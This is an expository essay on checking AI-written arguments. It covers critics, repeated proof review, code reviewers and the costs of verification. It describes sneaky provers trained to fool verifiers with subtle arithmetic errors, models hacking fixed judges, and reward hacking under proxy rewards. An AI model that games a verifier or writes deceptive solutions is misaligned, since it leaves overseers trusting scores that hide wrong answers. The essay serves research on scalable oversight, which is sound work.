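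A weak critic may still help by suggesting what to reconsider. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model commented on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model tried again. On 60 competition problems, the weaker model alone solved 40% and the stronger model alone solved 72%. With the weaker model's comments, the stronger model solved 75%, which is two more problems.

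Some of the benefit in these experiments probably came from trying again. On a test of following instructions, the stronger model succeeded at least once in 16 tries on 78% of tasks without critiques and 91% with them. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, it still succeeded on 88%. On hard science questions, bad critiques eliminated the gain. The critic evidently didn't need to know the answer to help on those questions, but its advice had to be sound.

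### Checking harder as the prover improves

If provers keep getting better at writing convincing arguments, the verifier can respond by checking longer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built this into the training described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* in late 2025. The model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose and earns reward when a verifier accepts them. As its proofs improve, some contain flaws that the verifier misses on a single reading. DeepSeek therefore used repeated checks to label new proofs, and trained the verifier on the results:

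1. The verifier writes several independent reviews of a proof.
2. When a review reports a flaw, a model judges several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the harshest reviews survive, the proof gets their low score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets full marks. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This procedure relies on Christiano's point that judging a reported flaw is easier than finding one. It completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek reports that the procedure's labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

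The second step also discourages invented flaws. Before DeepSeek introduced it, a verifier could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right low score while citing flaws that weren't there. Training with the second step raised the average quality of the reviews from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier scored proofs. But the same model was used both for this step and to measure the improvement, so part of the gain may reflect the verifier learning to write reviews that this model scores highly.

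For the hardest competition problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before it started revising. It then revised the most promising proofs until one passed all 64 reviews, or for at most 16 rounds. Experts graded the best proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant scored 90.

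Suppose a single review has only a 5% chance of catching a certain flaw. If the reviews are independent, 64 of them catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

But as with repeated checks of single steps, a flaw in the verifier's blind spot gets past all 64 reviews. Repeated reviews also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each review had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, only 53% of correct proofs would pass all 64. In DeepSeek's test, every proof that fully solved a problem passed all 64, so false alarms on those proofs must have been rare.

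The same model wrote and checked the proofs and often needed many rounds to find a correct one, which counts against the idea that a verifier must already have the answer. DeepSeek found that the model could reject its own flawed proofs when it reviewed them separately. But before DeepSeek trained it to assess itself, the model tended to call its proof correct when it wrote and judged the proof in one go, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

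In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much effort it takes to check code. The company uses a version of its coding model, Codex, to review proposed changes to programs. This reviewer found a large share of the known serious flaws even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When the researchers reduced its computation budget, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

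An earlier model reviewer had found all the known flaws, and people had confirmed them. The test therefore couldn't include flaws that both the model and people had missed, which are the ones a dishonest prover would try to create.

Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some real flaws in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a reviewer that often wastes their time. They judge a comment by its expected benefit:

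P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment that is right half the time then saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average, while one that is right 10% of the time loses eight. Withholding the second comment makes sense in everyday programming, but it lets a suspected flaw through. For training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer a reviewer that catches as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

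### The price of producing and checking proofs

The costs of AI-written proofs suggest that checking can be cheap for a model and still expensive for people. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives the cost of checking proofs with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. One method asks for a single verdict on the whole proof. The other rewrites the proof as separate blocks, checks that the rewriting is faithful, and then checks each block. The reported totals work out as follows for one check:

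| | Whole proof at once | Block by block |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to a competition problem | 2 cents | 17 cents |
| Proof in a research paper | 9 cents | 97 cents |

Producing new proofs costs far more. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that spends over $200 on each open problem it attempts. However, part of that money pays for checking, because the system repeatedly uses leading models both to write proofs and to criticise them. The critic also interprets the problem the same way as the proof writer, so it is unlikely to catch a misreading they share.

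*Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026) reports a more favourable case, in which a system called QED worked on problems about how substances spread in moving fluids. The work cost about $600 in total and took less than 36 hours. QED's verifier accepted 14 proofs, and an expert confirmed all of them, so the expert could concentrate on proofs that were likely to be right. With only 14 proofs, though, up to 19% of the proofs that QED accepts could be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

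Human checking remains a large part of the work. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) estimates that the AI computation behind a counterexample about AdaBoost, a machine-learning method, would have cost about $1,250. The collaboration still took a lot of human effort, which mostly shifted from producing arguments to checking them. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that AI agents helped to find and repeatedly audited. When the author posted it, nobody had finished checking every long argument by hand.

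Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that this imbalance will grow. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with formal proofs and put the computing cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Within a day, someone posted an apparently machine-written critique of one result, and a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it. Four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved, although the formal statement at issue was only 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that a specialist would need days to check whether the statement meant what it should, and few people have the necessary knowledge.

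Suppose a company produces 50 such results at $2,000 each. If each result takes a specialist three days to check, and ten specialists can each spare three days a year, they can check ten results a year. Each check may still be far easier than solving the problem, so premise 4 can be false even when most results go unchecked.

The verifier can respond by making the prover do more work. The statements of OpenAI's results contained 218 definitions written specially for them, and a reader had to compare each with its standard meaning. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using definitions from a shared library wherever they exist, because other mathematicians have already checked those. They also describe an OpenAI result from May 2026 that mathematicians accepted much faster. The day OpenAI announced it, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the argument that people could follow.

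## Verifiers that are robust only up to a limit

Another reply drops premise 1. Christiano argued in 2022 that people can delegate work to AI without a fully robust verifier, as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

### Three weaker targets

Partial robustness can mean any of these:

- soundness against provers of limited effort, such as those that can submit only ten arguments;
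- soundness on typical questions, meaning on average over questions like the ones in the test;
- soundness up to a stated false acceptance rate, such as 1% of wrong arguments.

Developers often combine the last two, which can be misleading. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong arguments on average over 1,000 questions might accept every wrong argument about ten of them and none about the rest. Someone who asks one of those ten questions has no protection from wrong arguments. Zhang and colleagues therefore want a limit on false acceptances that applies to each claim separately, whatever the prover does.

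People can meet this standard when checking the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices). Instead of redoing the multiplication, a person multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. If the person also makes a slip in 2% of tests, a wrong product passes five tests with probability at most 0.52⁵, or about 4%, and a correct product passes all five about 90% of the time. The person doesn't need to know the product, and a cleverer prover can't raise the 4%, provided it can't predict the random column.

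The guarantee comes from the structure of the problem, and Zhang and colleagues leave each application to supply its own. Nobody has a similar test for the claim that a schedule will suit the participants. For informal arguments, people usually have to measure the false acceptance rate on a sample that may not be typical. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small part of a test suite. On the whole suite, it agreed 51.9% of the time.

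### A rate is only as good as the search it has to withstand

Suppose 10% of arguments are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 arguments, it accepts 90 right ones and 9 wrong ones. About 91% of the accepted arguments are right, which is good enough for many purposes.

Now let a prover with a wrong answer make 500 independent tries. The chance that at least one gets through is

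1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

If all 900 provers with wrong answers do this, about 894 of them succeed. Even if all 100 provers with right answers also succeed, only 10% of the accepted answers are right, the same share as before checking. To keep a prover with a wrong answer to a 5% chance of success over 500 tries, the verifier could accept only about one in 10,000 wrong arguments.

Honest provers cause the same problem when they keep trying. With a perfect verifier, a model that solves a question on 2% of its attempts gets there after about fifty. With the imperfect verifier above, the first accepted answer is right with probability

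0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.65

and further attempts can't raise this figure. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this point about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. They found that a model's false acceptance rate was closely tied to how well it did on a single attempt, so no number of retries could bring a weak model up to the level of a sufficiently strong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten.

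A simple example shows why stopping early can help. Suppose a model solves each of half the questions on 50% of its attempts and can never solve the others. After five attempts, the verifier has accepted a right answer to about 94% of the solvable questions and a wrong answer to about 5% of the unsolvable ones. After 100 attempts, the figure for the unsolvable questions has risen to 63%, and almost all the answers accepted late are wrong.

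Picking the candidate that a verifier scores highest, out of many, is another kind of search. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* tests this on short programs built from six arithmetic operations. A program's true score is the share of eight test inputs for which it gives the right output. One verifier runs the programs, and the other is trained to predict their true scores from their length and the operations they contain. A single random program has a true score of 0.08 on average. With the first verifier, the top-scoring program out of 2,048 has a true score of 0.83. With the second, the true score of the top-scoring program peaks at around 512 candidates and falls to 0.10 at 2,048.

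The second verifier is deliberately crude, and in a larger set of programs the quality of its choices levelled off instead of getting worse. The same paper tested language models as judges of real code, and the stronger judge was more robust. A model instructed to deceive the judge failed to raise its scores, but the judge overrated some honest attempts at the same problems by 0.53. Selecting among honest attempts can therefore be enough to exploit a verifier.

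### Kirchner and colleagues' experiment

Kirchner and colleagues ran the first large test of whether a verifier can learn to withstand such a search. Their provers and verifiers were language models from the GPT-4 family, working on grade-school mathematics problems. The verifiers' pretraining compute ranged from one ten-thousandth of the prover's to the same amount. In each round, the verifier and the provers trained on separate sets of problems.

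To measure robustness, the researchers trained additional sneaky provers and counted the steps each took to fool the verifier. They used three forms of reward. Under two of them, an attack counted as successful once at least 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third rewarded only a high score from the verifier, and an attack counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

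The attacks took longer in later rounds. After the first round, none of them fooled a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three until the fifth round. The training failed at both extremes of size:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow |
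| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Verifiers that became harder to fool |
| Equal | Verifiers that did not become harder to fool, and strong provers whose solutions were hard to follow |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier was too weak to check anything, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right about the equal-sized verifier, matching the prover's capability doesn't make a verifier robust and may even make it easier for the prover to deceive.

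As the verifiers improved, the sneaky provers' mistakes became harder to spot. In one late example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest follows correctly from that figure, which rounds up to four gallons, or $100 per flatmate. The correct answer is three gallons, or $75 each.

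A verifier might also learn to recognise a sneaky prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues tested this with a very small model that only had to identify which prover had written a solution. It was almost perfect by the end of the first round, but little better than chance in the last. Style therefore can't explain much of the later verifiers' success, though it may explain some of the earlier ones'.

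### What the human checks showed

The researchers also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and kept 15,983 judgments after excluding four people who did no better than chance. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as they had been at the start, and many more of them were correct.

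For comparison, the team trained another prover only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but it began solving each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People became slower and less accurate at judging them.

The wrong solutions in the main human study were mistakes by provers that were trying to be right, and none came from the sneaky prover. Evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. They caught most of the wrong solutions, but fewer from later rounds. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice may have raised their accuracy or fatigue lowered it. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed. It is weak evidence that the sneaky prover had learned to fool people, and neither study shows that people became harder to fool.

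Making solutions easier to check also lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee report that the resulting prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only to be correct. Training the verifier and the provers also required an answer key. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where correct answers are hard to collect, as they are in most informal domains.

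### Whether these verifiers could have solved the problems

If verifiers can withstand strong provers on problems they can't solve, partial robustness doesn't require the ability to solve them. Kirchner and colleagues assume that their verifiers couldn't solve the problems alone, but they don't report testing this. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation could probably solve far fewer problems than the prover, but the problems were easy, and some verifiers may have been able to solve many of them. The experiment shows that a much smaller model can become harder to fool, but not how much of the task it could already solve.

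A cleaner but tiny case comes from Anil and colleagues, whose verifier looks for a blue plus but sees only part of the picture, so it can't find the plus reliably without the prover. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to make it answer "yes". Its "yes" answers were still right 99% of the time. Under the same attack, a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was wrong every time it said "yes". Anil and colleagues caution that their verifier might still accept false messages that are hard to find. The task also has an exact check, since a patch either contains a plus or doesn't.

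*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* measures what Kirchner and colleagues assumed. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of a set of mathematics problems by itself. A stronger model trained only on the judge's verdicts rose from slightly below the judge's accuracy to a peak of 72.6%. When a critic argued against each solution, the peak rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key.

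So the judge's verdicts were good enough to train a model that outperformed it. But the stronger model may already have had most of the ability it needed. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how well the judge did on the one-third of problems it couldn't solve, which are the ones that matter for premise 4.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the rewriting to a second model, the translator, which must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator is given the right answer so that it can argue convincingly for a wrong one.

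The solver got 57.0% of grade-school problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. When Kim and Lee trained a single model to do both jobs, as Kirchner and colleagues did, it got only 22.3% right. They acknowledge that part of this difference may come from giving the single model no room to reason before it wrote its proof.

The translator preserves the solver's mistakes as well as its successes. About 43% of its solutions argue for a wrong answer, and the verifier has to catch them. The accuracy figures don't show how often it does. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests some improvement. However, Kim and Lee trained for only two rounds and tested no human readers.

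### Training against a judge that stays the same

In these games, the verifier gets new training each round. Many developers instead keep the judge fixed while the model trains against it, which gives the model thousands of steps to find outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, measured this for twelve pairs of small models on grade-school problems. Before training, Wang set each judge to accept 80% of right answers. One judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 16% of wrong answers at that setting, so r/w was 5. Late in training it accepted 47% of them, so r/w was at most about 2, since r can't exceed 1. For a judge with 3 billion parameters, the false acceptance rate rose from 27% to 86%, which leaves r/w at 1.2 or less. Accuracy on new problems didn't detectably improve in any pair. Training the larger of the two provers with an answer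 key instead of a judge raised its accuracy by about five points.

In one example, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The solution correctly finds 5, 8 and 28, but gives their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it, although redoing one addition would have exposed the error. These judges had to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, without working through the steps, so the result reflects their quick impressions more than their ability to check carefully.

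Within each family of models, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. In nearly all pairs, the judge was at least as large as the prover, so a judge can be fooled even when it isn't the weaker model.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence that a judge has to know the answer. Zhou had a model write solutions, judge them and train on its own verdicts. The share of solutions it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was right stayed at about 20%. Judges from other companies accepted many of the same wrong answers. Even a panel of three judges that had to be unanimous accepted 55% of them, up from 44% before training.

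Telling the judge to recompute the answer hardly helped. With the proposed answer in view, it still accepted 72% of wrong ones. Zhou then made the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, and the false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so

w ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy)

This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so w could be at most about 0.07.

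Such a judge solves the task itself and then compares answers, as the four-premise argument predicts, so the prover saves it no work. However, Zhou suppressed the prover's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so the judge had little argument to check. When the provers reasoned at length, about 84% of their answers were right before training, and after training the judge overestimated their accuracy by only nine points. The additional reasoning made wrong answers rarer, but the judge still accepted 54% of them.

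The original judge could also solve most of the problems, yet it accepted wrong answers until it had to commit to its own answer first. A verifier that can solve a problem can evidently still be fooled if it doesn't use that ability.

Judges that reason before giving a verdict do better, but the improvement is hard to interpret without an answer key, because better work and more effective deception can produce the same score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares small judges with and without reasoning on open-ended tasks, using a much larger model to label the training data and serve as the standard of quality. Models readily exploited the judges that didn't reason. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored well by the larger model's standard, but they did so by learning to write answers that also deceive other judges.

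A critic can keep a fixed judge reliable for longer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge's accuracy fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Weakening the judge sped up the decline, but an extra round of debate compensated. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A cap of up to 150 words fixed this, though some valid objections may need more room.

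### A theorem about safe proxies

These failures might seem unavoidable because of a theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Developers want a model to earn a high true reward, such as for being right, but often train it on a proxy, such as a verifier's verdict. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns a higher true reward than another but a lower proxy reward.

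Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom seems safe, since it never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order.

The proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic and the kitchen earns two thirds of the maximum true reward and half of the maximum proxy reward. A robot that cleans all three rooms with probability 60%, and otherwise does nothing, earns an average of 60% of each maximum. The second robot therefore earns more proxy reward than the first but less true reward.

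A similar mixture exists whenever a policy earns different fractions of the two rewards. If all policies are allowed, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The same is true if the only policies allowed are nearly optimal ones, or ones that rarely act at random. For any finite list of policies, an inexact but unhackable proxy does exist, with one exception. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies this exception as a degenerate case in which the policies' average behaviour varies along a single line.

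Applied to verifiers, the theorem sets a stricter standard than full robustness, so it does not show that only a perfect judge of truth is safe to train against. A fully robust verifier may reject correct solutions that come in an unfamiliar form. Suppose one prover is always right but always uses such a form, while another is right half the time and uses the accepted form. The first earns the higher true reward, but the second earns the higher reward from the verifier, so the two rewards form a hackable pair. Yet the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, and a prover that gets every solution accepted must always be right.

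Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts every reversal equally, however small the difference and however unlikely the model is to find it. They also stress that a model trained on a hackable proxy won't necessarily hack it. They conclude that developers who train on a proxy must limit either the policies available to the model or how hard it optimises. This amounts to aiming for soundness against provers of limited effort.

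### Knowing where the limit is

A verifier that survives one set of attacks may still fail against stronger ones. Kirchner and colleagues admit that their three attacks are far from complete, and that they have no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the same model family. The same problem appears in Tramèr's survey of detectors for altered photographs, many of which looked robust until later attacks broke them.

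A developer who trains the prover has some control over its strength. They can stop training after 8,000 steps if the verifier has withstood that many in tests, or allow the prover 10 submissions instead of 500. But the limit measured in those tests offers little protection against a prover that someone else has trained, or against next year's model, which may find in 100 steps what today's model finds in 10,000.

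Stopping in time also requires noticing when the verifier has begun to fail. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the model trained without a critic got better and then worse, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. The researchers could see the turning point because they had an answer key that the judge didn't have, but a developer without one would see only the rising scores.

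Occasional checks against real results can replace a full answer key. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* describes a model trained against a fixed, learned judge of computer programs. The judge's scores rose while the programs' real performance fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the judge with the real results for a tenth of the programs, final performance was six times as high as with the fixed judge.

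An economist's forecasts can be checked against results at the end of the year, and a conference schedule can be checked when participants fill in a survey. Both checks come too late for someone who must decide before the results arrive. If a law might give an official unlimited power, the first clear evidence that it does could come when someone uses that power.
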